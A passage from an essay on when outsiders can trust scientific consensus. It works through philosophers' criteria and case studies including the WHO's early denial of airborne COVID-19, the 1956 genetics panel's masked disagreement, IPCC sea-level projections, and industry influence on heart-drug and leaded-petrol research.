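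Diversity also helps counter biases that nobody has thought of, much as randomisation balances unknown differences between patients in a trial. Miller cites the intelligence tests that the US government gave to newly arrived immigrants in the 1920s, which required knowledge of American culture. Testers who had grown up elsewhere would probably have noticed this problem.

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher of science, disagrees with Miller about diversity. According to Miller, Stegenga thinks diverse groups do better mainly because they include more of the evidence and assess it by more criteria. Stegenga thinks more rigorous methods could achieve the same, and that too much diversity makes it harder to constrain people's judgements. The tobacco example seems to favour Miller, because researchers with a shared interest can follow rigorous methods in every study they run and still avoid running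 the studies that would embarrass them.

### From the conditions to knowledge

Miller's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, the consensus is probably based on knowledge.
2. The competing explanations are luck, epistemic misfortune and non-cognitive motives.
3. If a consensus meets the three conditions, all of these competing explanations are poor.
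4. So a consensus that meets the conditions is probably based on knowledge, and an outsider may believe the claim because the field agrees on it.

Miller regards the first premise as trivial, but it holds only if the best explanation is also good enough, a qualification he mentions only briefly. Suppose an outsider gives knowledge a 40% chance of explaining a consensus, a shared bias 30%, career pressure 20% and luck 10%. Knowledge is then the best explanation, but there is still a 60% chance that something else explains the agreement.

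The second premise is fairly safe because its categories are broad. If people agree without knowledge, they weren't aiming at the truth, something misled them, or they were right by chance.

The third premise is the weakest, because a community can meet all three conditions even when the available evidence is misleading. Around 1880, physicists in several countries agreed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. They used the same mathematics and standards of proof, and evidence from optics and electromagnetism seemed to support this. More social diversity might have helped, but it is hard to see which missing group would have objected.

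Miller could reply that the physicists did know the empirical content of their theory, since engineers still use the equations from that period. This reply is often good enough for outsiders who care about a risk. A minister who wants to know how high the flood will be can ignore what physicists think water ultimately consists of. But the reply doesn't help if the predictions themselves are untested, as they often are with new or rare hazards.

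Miller's second condition, that varied evidence seems to agree, is also difficult for outsiders to check fully. Without training, they can check, for instance, whether a claim about a chemical rests on both animal studies and studies of exposed workers. They will find it much harder to tell whether anyone has left out contrary evidence.

The conditions therefore make a false consensus less likely, but nobody has measured by how much. A consensus that fails them may still be true. Miller stresses that the experts' reasons may then be perfectly good, but their agreement adds no support of its own.

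### How a field handles criticism

Another approach is to ask how a community treats its critics. The philosopher Helen Longino had proposed four norms for this a decade before Miller published his conditions:

- the community has public venues for criticism, such as journals
- its members take up criticism and respond to it
- they evaluate theories by publicly recognised standards
- only intellectual ability and relevant expertise decide who may take part

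Longino holds that agreement counts as collective knowledge if it emerges under these norms. An outsider can check whether some of them are met without understanding the science, for example by seeing whether a journal prints objections and whether anyone answers them.

Alvin Goldman objects that the norms are either too loose or too strict, depending on how they are read. Creationists who run their own peer-reviewed journals satisfy the loose reading, while biologists who don't answer creationists violate the strict one. Longino answers that real criticism from the full variety of perspectives would eliminate creationism.

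Miller thinks that even strict norms can't guarantee knowledge. Two communities could both follow the norms while studying the same question, but if someone in only one of them thinks of a better theory, that community may adopt it while the other keeps the old one. Under Longino's account, each community's theory would count as knowledge, although the two contradict each other. A community can answer every objection it receives and still be wrong because nobody raised the right one.

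The historian of science Naomi Oreskes at first looked for five marks of a good theory: inductive support, successful predictions, survival of attempts to refute it, consilience and explanatory success. In 2007 she argued that the theory of human-caused climate change has all of them. Miller objects that this argument makes no use of the consensus. The theory would have the same marks if only a minority of scientists accepted it, and anyone able to recognise them wouldn't need to ask what scientists think.

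Oreskes later made scrutiny central to her argument, in a 2019 *Time* magazine piece that Hibbins summarises in *Why we should trust scientific consensus*. She argued that scientists look hard for faults in each other's work, in public and before a large and varied audience, and that they never stop, because new evidence can always reopen a question. A false claim is therefore unlikely to survive long enough to become a consensus.

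Hibbins worries mainly that scrutiny is often lax in practice. Journals prefer positive results, and many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If they detect 80% of the true effects and mistakenly find an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses, they will report 80 real effects and 45 false ones. More than a third of their positive findings will be wrong, even though every study used the usual 5% standard.

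Hibbins distinguishes active consensus, which has survived rigorous scrutiny, from passive consensus, an assumption that most researchers share but have never properly tested. The old belief that maggots arise spontaneously from dead flesh was a passive consensus. He admits that laypeople will struggle to tell the two apart. It helps to ask when and how researchers last tried to prove the claim wrong.

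### Ninety-five per cent

Peter Vickers proposes a simpler test for outsiders. According to Miller, Vickers considers a scientific claim "future-proof", meaning that later science will not overturn it, if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accept it. One example is the claim that the Earth has an iron core.

Vickers acknowledges that if scientists start trying to reach the 95% threshold, they may suppress or pressure dissenters, which would make the figure meaningless. He also assumes that science will keep working more or less as it does now.

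The percentage also depends on who counts as a member of the community. A claim may have 98% support among toxicologists but 70% among toxicologists and epidemiologists together, and an outsider needs some knowledge of the subject to decide whether to include the epidemiologists. The threshold works best for textbook science, where this choice hardly affects the answer. It won't help much with a new risk, because few claims about it will have reached 95% support in any community by the time people need to act.

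### The early rejection of airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the WHO published a social media post that began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughing, sneezing or speaking, and that these soon fall to the ground. It made an exception for medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube, that can create a fine mist. It advised people to wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart.

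The WHO relied mainly on infection-control specialists, most of them clinicians and epidemiologists, and many hospital specialists elsewhere shared their view. Aerosol physicists and ventilation engineers, who study how particles move through indoor air, had little influence on the advice.

The disagreement turned partly on a number. The WHO called particles larger than 5 to 10 micrometres droplets and treated only smaller ones as able to stay airborne. Stokes' law gives the speed at which a small sphere falls through still air,

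$$v = \frac{\rho g d^2}{18\eta},$$

where $d$ is the sphere's diameter, $\rho$ its density, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\eta$ the viscosity of air. A 5-micrometre ball of water falls at about 0.76 millimetres per second and needs about 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres. A 20-micrometre ball falls 16 times faster, but it still takes about two minutes, which gives somebody nearby plenty of time to inhale it. Under the WHO's definition it was a droplet.

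The two sides also relied on different evidence. The infection-control specialists looked mainly at patterns of infection. An analysis of about 75,000 Chinese cases had not reported airborne transmission. Most patients caught the virus from someone close to them, and each patient infected two or three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, a classic airborne disease. The specialists also wanted researchers to recover live virus from the air.

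The aerosol scientists started with measurements of what people exhale and how air moves, then added evidence from particular outbreaks. On 10 March 2020, 61 people attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington. One of them had symptoms, and 52 others became confirmed or probable cases. In a restaurant in Guangzhou, three families at neighbouring tables became infected although video recordings showed no close contact between them. The scientists also pointed out that infection at close range isn't evidence for droplets over aerosols, because fine particles are most concentrated near the person who exhales them.

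In early April, 36 experts on aerosols and air quality appealed to the WHO. The physicist Lidia Morawska and others from the group got a meeting, but the WHO kept its position. On 6 July Morawska and Donald Milton, who studies infectious aerosols, published an open letter in the journal *Clinical Infectious Diseases* with the support of 239 scientists. They conceded that not everyone accepted airborne transmission, but argued that the evidence was strong enough to justify precautions, including better ventilation and less crowding indoors.

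Three days later the WHO said it could not rule out short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, though it thought droplets and contaminated surfaces might also explain the outbreaks. In April 2021 it said in its public guidance that aerosols could remain suspended or travel further than a metre, and in December 2021 it began to use the word "airborne" there.

In April 2024, after a long consultation across several disciplines, the WHO published new terminology. People emit "infectious respiratory particles" in a continuous range of sizes, with no sharp boundary between droplets and aerosols. Diseases spread "through the air" when someone inhales these particles or the particles land on someone's eyes, nose or mouth.

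### What outsiders could have noticed in 2020

Oreskes's account would have given the earliest reason for doubt. In March 2020 researchers had known about the virus for about three months, so no claim about how it spread could have survived years of attempts to refute it. The specialists had largely carried over assumptions about droplets from other respiratory infections. In Hibbins's terms this was closer to a passive consensus, and the word "FACT" was too strong for it.

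Miller's diversity condition could have helped early on, but only someone who asked about the advisers' disciplines rather than their nationalities. The WHO's advisers came from many countries, which would have been reassuring, but they lacked variety in their disciplines. An outsider could have noticed this by asking who studies how long particles float, though few people outside the field would have thought to ask.

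Another common piece of advice, to be wary of experts who make authoritative claims outside their own field, would have been misleading in Morawska's case. Miller gives this warning with an example from the same pandemic. In May 2020 Israel's National Security Council formed a panel on how to exit the coronavirus crisis, and most of its members were physicists who had never worked on health. Morawska was also a physicist disagreeing with doctors about a disease, but how particles move through a room is a physics question, and she had studied it for years.

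The case for Miller's consilience condition became clearer in May, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the choir investigation. Anyone could now read about an outbreak that was hard to explain by droplets. Solomon's standard would also have been a reason for caution, since the rival theory now had a success of its own. But the WHO discussed such outbreaks and offered another explanation for them, so an outsider could still have thought that the evidence was consistent.

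By July, it was fairly clear under Tucker's test that no particular bias explained the dissent. The letter's 239 supporters worked in many countries and included doctors and virologists as well as engineers, so it is hard to name an interest they all shared. Vickers's threshold of 95% agreement would also have led to caution, because nobody could assume it was met once these scientists counted as members of the relevant community. Missing the threshold would not have shown that they were right.

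Longino's norms would have been harder to apply at the time. The critics had places to publish, but applying the norms also meant judging whether the WHO took their criticism seriously, and the public knew little about the April meeting until newspapers reported on it in July.

The lack of shared standards became obvious mostly in hindsight. Infection-control specialists tended to use "airborne" for diseases like measles that spread over long distances and require special precautions in hospitals. Aerosol scientists used it for anything people inhale from the air, even at close range. The two groups were therefore disagreeing partly about the meaning of a word, though both thought they were disagreeing only about the virus.

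The origin of the 5-micrometre boundary also came to light late, in 2021, when a group that included the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr traced it to old research on tuberculosis. Particles have to be smaller than about 5 micrometres to reach the deep parts of the lung where tuberculosis takes hold, and later authors seem to have mistaken this for the size below which particles float.

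## Agreed statements that hide disagreement or leave out the worst cases

The specialists who advised the WHO in 2020 seem to have believed what they told the public. In other cases, experts have signed joint statements while knowing that they disagreed about the contents. This is called masking, when a group presents a united position that conceals disagreement among its members.

A committee can agree on a single figure without masking disagreement if it also publishes its members' own figures. Suppose a minister asks Ames and Brandt, the engineers who inspected the dam, for one estimate of the chance that its failure will be a burst. Ames thinks it is 1 in 100 and Brandt 1 in 1,000, so they settle on 1 in 300. This is an honest compromise if they also report their own estimates, because the minister can then see how much depends on which of them is right. They would be masking their disagreement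 if they reported only the 1 in 300 and called it their joint finding.

They could also write that there is "a significant chance" of a burst, which both could sign without changing their minds. Delegates at the 1994 Cairo population conference reached agreement in roughly this way, by using flexible terms. A careful reader can often spot vague wording, but masking is harder to detect because a precise statement looks the same whether or not the people who wrote it privately agreed.

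### The geneticists' report of 1956

The standard example comes from Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the mid-1950s, when fallout from bomb tests worried the public, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of leading geneticists to advise on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The geneticists agreed that radiation causes mutations, that people can pass these on to their children, and that even a small dose does some damage, but they disagreed about how much damage it does.

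Members of the panel separately estimated how many children, over the next one to ten generations, would suffer if the population received a given dose. According to Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist who has studied the panel's papers, the highest estimate was hundreds of times the lowest, and the panel did not publish the full set because it would have undermined the recommendations (*Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*, 2015). The published report advised that people's reproductive organs should receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources before the age of 30.

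According to Miller, Beatty found that the geneticists hid their disagreement for two reasons. They feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if they saw the biologists quarrelling, and they were convinced that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

Both motives would have been just as strong if a limit of 10 roentgens had been far too high or needlessly low, so the panel's unanimity about the limit gave outsiders almost no evidence that it was right. The panel's agreement that radiation causes inherited damage was stronger evidence, because the members also held that view in private. But someone who read only the report couldn't tell which of its statements the panel really agreed on.

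Calabrese accuses the panel's members of something much worse than masking disagreement, which is ignoring human data that challenged their conclusions, according to UMass Amherst's *New Calabrese Paper Continues Criticism of NAS*. An abstract reproduced by Adams (2014), in *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56*, adds that some members exaggerated the risk to promote their own science. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, conclude from the letters of four panelists that a third party wrote the panel's report to the public.

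Calabrese has spent much of his career arguing that small doses of harmful agents can be good for people, so he has a stake in discrediting the panel. His evidence that the estimates varied widely doesn't show that the panel exaggerated. With estimates so far apart, the true harm could have been much larger or much smaller than the public supposed.

### The linear model since 1956

The panel recommended that regulators stop assuming a safe threshold and treat harm as proportional to dose. Regulators later applied this linear no-threshold model to cancer. Under the model, each extra unit of dose adds the same risk, so even the smallest dose carries some risk.

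Nobody has been able to check this directly at low doses. The usual estimate is that one rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation, causes about 5 extra cancer deaths among 10,000 people. About 2,000 of the 10,000 will die of solid cancers anyway. Two unexposed groups of 10,000 would typically differ by about 45 such deaths through chance alone, far more than the 5 extra deaths researchers would be looking for. They would need around 5 million people in each group for the expected difference to reach even two standard errors, and the groups would have to match in smoking, diet and general health.

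The evidence is better at higher doses. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in 2026, reviews it. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem, and below that, chance and small biases obscure any effect. A study published in 2023 followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Their death rate from solid cancers rose with dose, and the rise per unit of dose was no smaller when the researchers looked only at doses below about 10 rem, though that estimate was imprecise.

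Opponents of the model answer that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses, so a straight line drawn from high doses could exaggerate the harm. Some claim that small doses are beneficial. In three petitions in 2015, opponents asked the Commission to abandon the model. It refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported basing regulation on the idea that small doses are beneficial.

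In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, the rule that operators must keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable". *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he stated in the order that both lack a sound scientific basis and can force nuclear plants to guard against radiation levels below natural background. The Energy Department dropped ALARA for its own reactors without a public rulemaking.

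The Commission's proposal, published in July 2026, keeps the linear model and drops ALARA. The Commission considered setting a dose below which it would assume no cancer risk, but found no scientific consensus that such a threshold exists. One analysis it cites concludes that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, while the proposal would keep the limit for workers at 5 rem a year. Below that limit, operators would follow fixed steps, such as training workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitoring those who might receive more than 0.5 rem.

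Operators could also argue that a protective measure costs too much. The Commission gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as an example of a reasonable price. On the usual estimate, preventing one death requires avoiding about 2,000 person-rem, so the price comes to about $10 million per life. This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, so the Commission is still using the linear model at the low doses where it complains that people have applied it too cautiously.

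Supporters of the change say operators have come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible". The American Nuclear Society, a professional body quoted by Zhang, argues that minimising doses in this way can do more harm than good. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that Ho Nieh, the Commission's chairman, thinks clearer rules would help companies design new, smaller reactors faster. The Commission estimates that the change would save the nuclear industry about $9.5 million a year. That is little for an industry with more than 90 power reactors, though the estimate may not account for faster development.

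On the other side, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that data support the linear model well and that ALARA follows naturally from it. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, argues that loosening the rules without new research won't speed up nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*. Some advocates of nuclear power also want to keep the model. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports the Commission on that point but has concerns about other parts of the proposal.

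Regulators still use the linear model, though it is not an established fact at low doses. Inherited disease, the harm that most worried the 1956 panel, now looks like a smaller risk than many of its members feared, since studies of the bomb survivors' children have found no clear increase. The events of 1956 are very little evidence about whether the 2023 study of nuclear workers is right. But by hiding their disagreement, the geneticists gave the model's opponents a grievance they still cite 70 years later.

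### The 2007 sea-level range

Experts can mislead outsiders about a risk without hiding anything. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range included ice flowing into the sea at the rates of 1993–2003 but excluded rapid changes in that flow. The IPCC stated this beside the numbers, and added that it could not give an upper bound because it understood ice sheets too poorly.

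In 2007, the IPCC could estimate how much seawater expands as it warms and how fast mountain glaciers melt. Satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up in Greenland and West Antarctica, but the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this, so the IPCC had no figure that everyone could defend. It left further acceleration out of the sum, which gave the same total as assuming there would be none. A planner who copied only the range would have prepared for at most 59 centimetres of sea-level rise. The IPCC's 2001 range had gone up to 88, so the planner might even have thought the danger had shrunk.

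Ames and Brandt both consider a slow failure of the dam almost certain. If they counted only that outcome, they would report 10 expected deaths. But Ames expects about 1,010 and Brandt about 110, so leaving out the part they disagree about would produce a figure that neither believes.

The climate scientist James Hansen complained in 2007 that his colleagues were too reticent about ice sheets, partly because scientists who warn of danger fear that others will accuse them of crying wolf. He pointed out that ice loss could accelerate. If the ice sheets raised the sea by 1 centimetre in the decade from 2005 and the contribution doubled every decade, the total by 2095 would be

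$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 256 = 511 \text{ centimetres.}$$

Hansen offered this as an illustration, and so far the ice sheets have lost ice more slowly than in his example. From 2016 to 2020 they lost about 370 billion tonnes a year, which raises the sea by roughly 1 centimetre a decade, while his example required 2 centimetres.

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues made a more general criticism in *Science* the same year. They thought the IPCC's search for consensus had helped establish that humans are warming the climate. But once governments accept this, they also need to know about extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. Oppenheimer's group wanted the IPCC to report disagreements between models and make more use of experts' judgements where models fail.

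In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber, Willy Aspinall and others asked 22 experts how much ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. For warming of 5°C, the experts' pooled median was 51 centimetres, with a 1-in-20 chance of more than 178. An earlier survey by Bamber and Aspinall, published in 2013, had put the 1-in-20 figure at 84 centimetres, though the two surveys did not use identical warming scenarios. The 178 centimetres from ice sheets alone is about three times the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise from all sources.

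These surveys fill a gap the IPCC left, but they don't provide 22 independent estimates for Antarctica. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. With very high emissions, the model projected that Antarctica alone would raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100. Most of the experts had presumably read about it before they answered. In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and others published a revised version with a central estimate of about a third of a metre.

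### Do climate scientists avoid drama?

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues extended Hansen's complaint to the whole field. In *Climate change prediction*, they argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they prize restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues also suggest that attacks on prominent climate scientists may have made others more cautious still.

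Their evidence comes from comparing the IPCC's predictions with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models in the 2007 report. The IPCC's projections also left out carbon from melting permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

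Brysse and colleagues acknowledge some overestimates. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and its next three were about right on temperature. Several of the reviews they cite used overlapping data, so those reviews are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Oppenheimer co-wrote both this paper and the 2007 criticism in *Science*.

The IPCC's record looks better over a longer period. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared its mid-1990s projection of sea-level rise with three decades of satellite measurements. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by about 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre.

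So the least-drama hypothesis looks right about ice but doubtful as a general account of climate projections. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Harvard climate researcher Alexis Berg also rejects the claim that his field badly underestimated warming, saying that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. However, a good central forecast over 30 years doesn't test whether scientists have described unlikely, extreme outcomes well. If scientists give an outcome a 5% chance of happening by 2100, its absence in 2025 is almost no evidence for or against their estimate.

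### Are the worst climate scenarios neglected?

Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have dangerously neglected catastrophic climate change, including the possibility of societal collapse or human extinction. They cited counts showing that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more less often than its probability would justify. They blamed this partly on scientists' habit of avoiding dramatic claims and partly on the IPCC's consensus procedure. They proposed more research on how warming could lead to mass death, and on how climate damage might combine with war, famine and disease.

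Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme futures. Thousands of studies use a very high emissions scenario that now looks implausible, and many present it as where the world is heading without new policies. Burgess and his colleagues worried that more emphasis on catastrophe would distort policy and encourage despair. Kemp's group answered that high warming doesn't require implausible emissions, because the climate may respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than the central estimate suggests.

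Both sides could be right about the literature, because they are counting different things. A researcher can run a crop model with very high emissions without studying whether several failed harvests at once would start a war, which is the kind of question Kemp's group wants studied more. So neither the number of papers using the high-emissions scenario nor the number of times IPCC reports mention each temperature settles whether catastrophe is under-studied. A temperature can get few mentions because researchers have little reliable evidence about its effects.

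One reason for caution is that exaggerated warnings can erode trust. People have repeatedly predicted a climate apocalypse about 20 years ahead, and anyone who has seen several of those dates pass may ignore the next warning, even a sound one. Overstating the chance of the worst outcomes can also waste money, as would happen if the funder repaired the dam because of Ames's figure and Brandt was right.

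The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a temptation to exaggerate, similar to the geneticists' temptation to hide their differences. Critics often quote him as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. Brysse and colleagues print the whole passage, in which he describes a bind between being effective and being honest, and hopes scientists can be both.

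Scientists worried about their credibility have good reason to give a worst case a low probability, or to admit that nobody can estimate one, but little reason to leave it out, since readers who later discover the omission may also lose trust. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that uncertainty about how dangerous 3 or 4°C of warming would be is enough to justify cutting emissions. If so, scientists don't need to exaggerate the danger. The IPCC's 2021 report took roughly this approach to sea level. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100, and it stated separately that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because so little is known about how ice sheets break up.

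## Funding, ideology and who enters the field

Climate scientists may have understated the danger from ice sheets because they wanted to appear restrained. Money, ideology and who becomes a researcher can also shape a field's consensus, and outsiders can often see these influences without understanding the science.

### Two quick tests

Vladimir_M (2011) proposed two tests for judging how far to trust an unfamiliar field, in an essay on the discussion site LessWrong titled *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*.

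One test is whether the field has "low-hanging fruit", meaning problems that are both interesting and solvable. If it does, capable researchers can describe an honest plan in a grant application and carry it out. If a field has reached a dead end, or never had a sound method, its members are unlikely to admit this and change careers. Vladimir_M expects them to keep publishing work that looks like science but is increasingly pointless. He suspects this has happened in parts of theoretical physics and computer science. He also distrusts nutrition research, because researchers have great difficulty separating the effects of a food from everything else about the people who eat it, and can very easily produce weak studies that look plausible.

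The other test is whether anyone has an ideological or financial stake in the answers. Plenty of feasible studies of intelligence remain to be done, but Vladimir_M found the field so politically charged that he could not tell whom to believe. He says much the same about the history of the past two centuries, though he thinks historians do excellent work on topics that don't arouse strong feelings.

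He thinks strong ideological stakes do more damage to a field than a lack of solvable problems. He argues that researchers who lack solvable problems tend to exaggerate their contributions, but they still build on a sound base, and a careful reader can pick out the nonsense. A field with strong ideological stakes may have no sound base. He gives macroeconomics as an example of a field with both problems.

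The essay contains no data, only Vladimir_M's impressions. He could not think of an ideologically charged field with a reliably sound mainstream, but commenters suggested evolutionary biology and research on vaccines and AIDS. He himself gave an exception to the other test. Historical linguists do not know how to date the oldest language families, but they reject unsound methods for doing so.

The stake test is easier for outsiders to use. They can often look up who pays for research, but they need to know a subject fairly well to judge whether its problems are solvable.

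### How money can bias an honest field

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry money can bias a field without changing any researcher's mind. Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

Doctors thought irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so they hoped drugs that made the heartbeat more regular would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could also be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Morganroth had favoured it before he worked with the companies, so they did not have to persuade him. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly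 side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

The well-funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and advised the US drug regulator. Their measure became standard, even among researchers without industry money. Then a large randomised trial compared death rates. Its first report, in 1989, covered two of the drugs. Of the 730 patients taking one or the other, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed at least tens of thousands of people.

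To check that this could happen without any bias, even unconscious bias, they adapted Zollman's model of scientists choosing between two treatments. Their 20 simulated researchers update by Bayes' rule, and funding never affects how they reason. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. But each researcher measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better to some than it really is. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most often someone who runs many trials.

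Suppose 5 of the 20 researchers use a flattering method and everyone runs 75 trials a round. A newcomer has a 25% chance of learning that method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, they run 875 of the group's 2,000 trials, and the newcomer's chance rises to about 44%. Everyone else also sees more misleading results from those five.

In the simulations, even modest industry funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the odds further. Adding a public funder helped only if it ignored industry-funded work when judging applicants. If it simply supported the most productive researchers, it tended to pick those whom the company had made productive.

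The model shows that selection can bias a field of honest researchers, but not how often this happens. It also leaves out argument, so none of the simulated researchers questions whether a regular heartbeat is the right thing to measure. Real cardiologists did, and some of those with industry funding helped run the trial that exposed the danger.

A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device trials found that those with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. Companies may pay for trials of the most promising drugs, which would produce part of this difference without any bias. The medical blog Absolutely Maybe points out that the review did not define sponsorship precisely or measure its amount or type, so a company that ran a whole trial may count the same as one that only supplied the pills.

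*Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) argues against marking down a study for bias merely because industry paid for it. This could be right for every individual study even if the literature as a whole is biased. For example, each of the early heart-drug studies may have measured heartbeats accurately, but together they gave doctors false confidence that the drugs saved lives.

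### Who chooses to study a subject

Funders choose among people who have already decided to enter the field. A commenter on Vladimir_M's essay suggested that some fields attract mainly people who already accept their central claims. The commenter's examples included the philosophy of religion and New Testament studies, which he thought few nonbelievers would want to spend a career on.

In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Who enters the field could explain the whole gap if theists were about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose the subject. But the survey does not rule out that studying the arguments persuaded some of the specialists.

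People who fear a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it, as many AI safety researchers have done. It therefore helps to ask whether a field's members formed their opinion before or after they joined. If most already feared the risk when they joined, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It is much stronger evidence if many joined as sceptics and changed their minds.

Leading researchers can also affect who joins a field. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

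Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm to group papers by topic and identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had worked. They also found 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. They compared how publication changed in the two groups to separate the effect of a star's death from trends that affected both.

After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by other scientists rose by about 9%. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The extra papers were also unusually influential, as the number of papers by non-collaborators that eventually ranked in the most-cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%.

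Few of the stars had been in a position to block outsiders. In their last five years, three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to compete with a famous scientist. They also seem to have entered less often when the star's collaborators held influential positions, though several of these comparisons were statistically uncertain.

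When the experts in a small subfield agree, some people who might have disagreed may never have joined it. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers worked on much the same questions with newer ideas, and found little sign that they overturned earlier findings, so the study does not show that the star scientists were wrong. The pattern may differ outside the life sciences.

### Leaded petrol

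For decades, research on the safety of leaded petrol depended on money from one industry and the authority of one man. In 1921, General Motors began looking for a way to stop engines knocking, and it found that tetraethyl lead worked. Workers who made the additive soon began to go mad and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, gives 13 to 15 known deaths, while *Ethyl lead gas history* lists at least 19.

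At a meeting called by the US Surgeon General in 1925, several health scientists predicted that leaded petrol would increase the amount of lead in people's bodies. In 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public. Within a few years, nearly all American petrol contained lead.

The leading expert was Robert Kehoe, a pathologist whom General Motors had asked to advise on the deaths. He was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a laboratory that opened with Ethyl's support. According to Needleman, industry provided almost all the money for lead research over the next 50 years, and most of it went to Kehoe.

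Kehoe argued that lead is a natural part of the human body. He had found it in the blood of workers who did not handle the petrol additive, but they worked in the same plant as people who did. When critics objected, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too, but they were eating from dishes that contained lead. Because both groups were exposed, his tests could not show how much lead an unexposed person has. He would have found "normal" lead whether or not petrol was poisoning people.

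The geochemist Clair Patterson was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth when he found much more lead in his samples than theory predicted. He built an extremely clean laboratory, with filtered air and purified chemicals, and measured Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. He concluded that people's bodies contained about 100 times as much lead as they did before industry.

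In a 1965 article, Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical. Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended accepting it so that Patterson would display his own ignorance. Needleman reports that visitors from Ethyl then offered Patterson research money, hoping for favourable results. Patterson refused, and afterwards lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

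At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. This was probably true, since few others had received money to study it. In 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency funded a National Research Council study of airborne lead. Kehoe became a consultant to the study, but the organisers left out Patterson and three other prominent scientists who thought the danger was serious.

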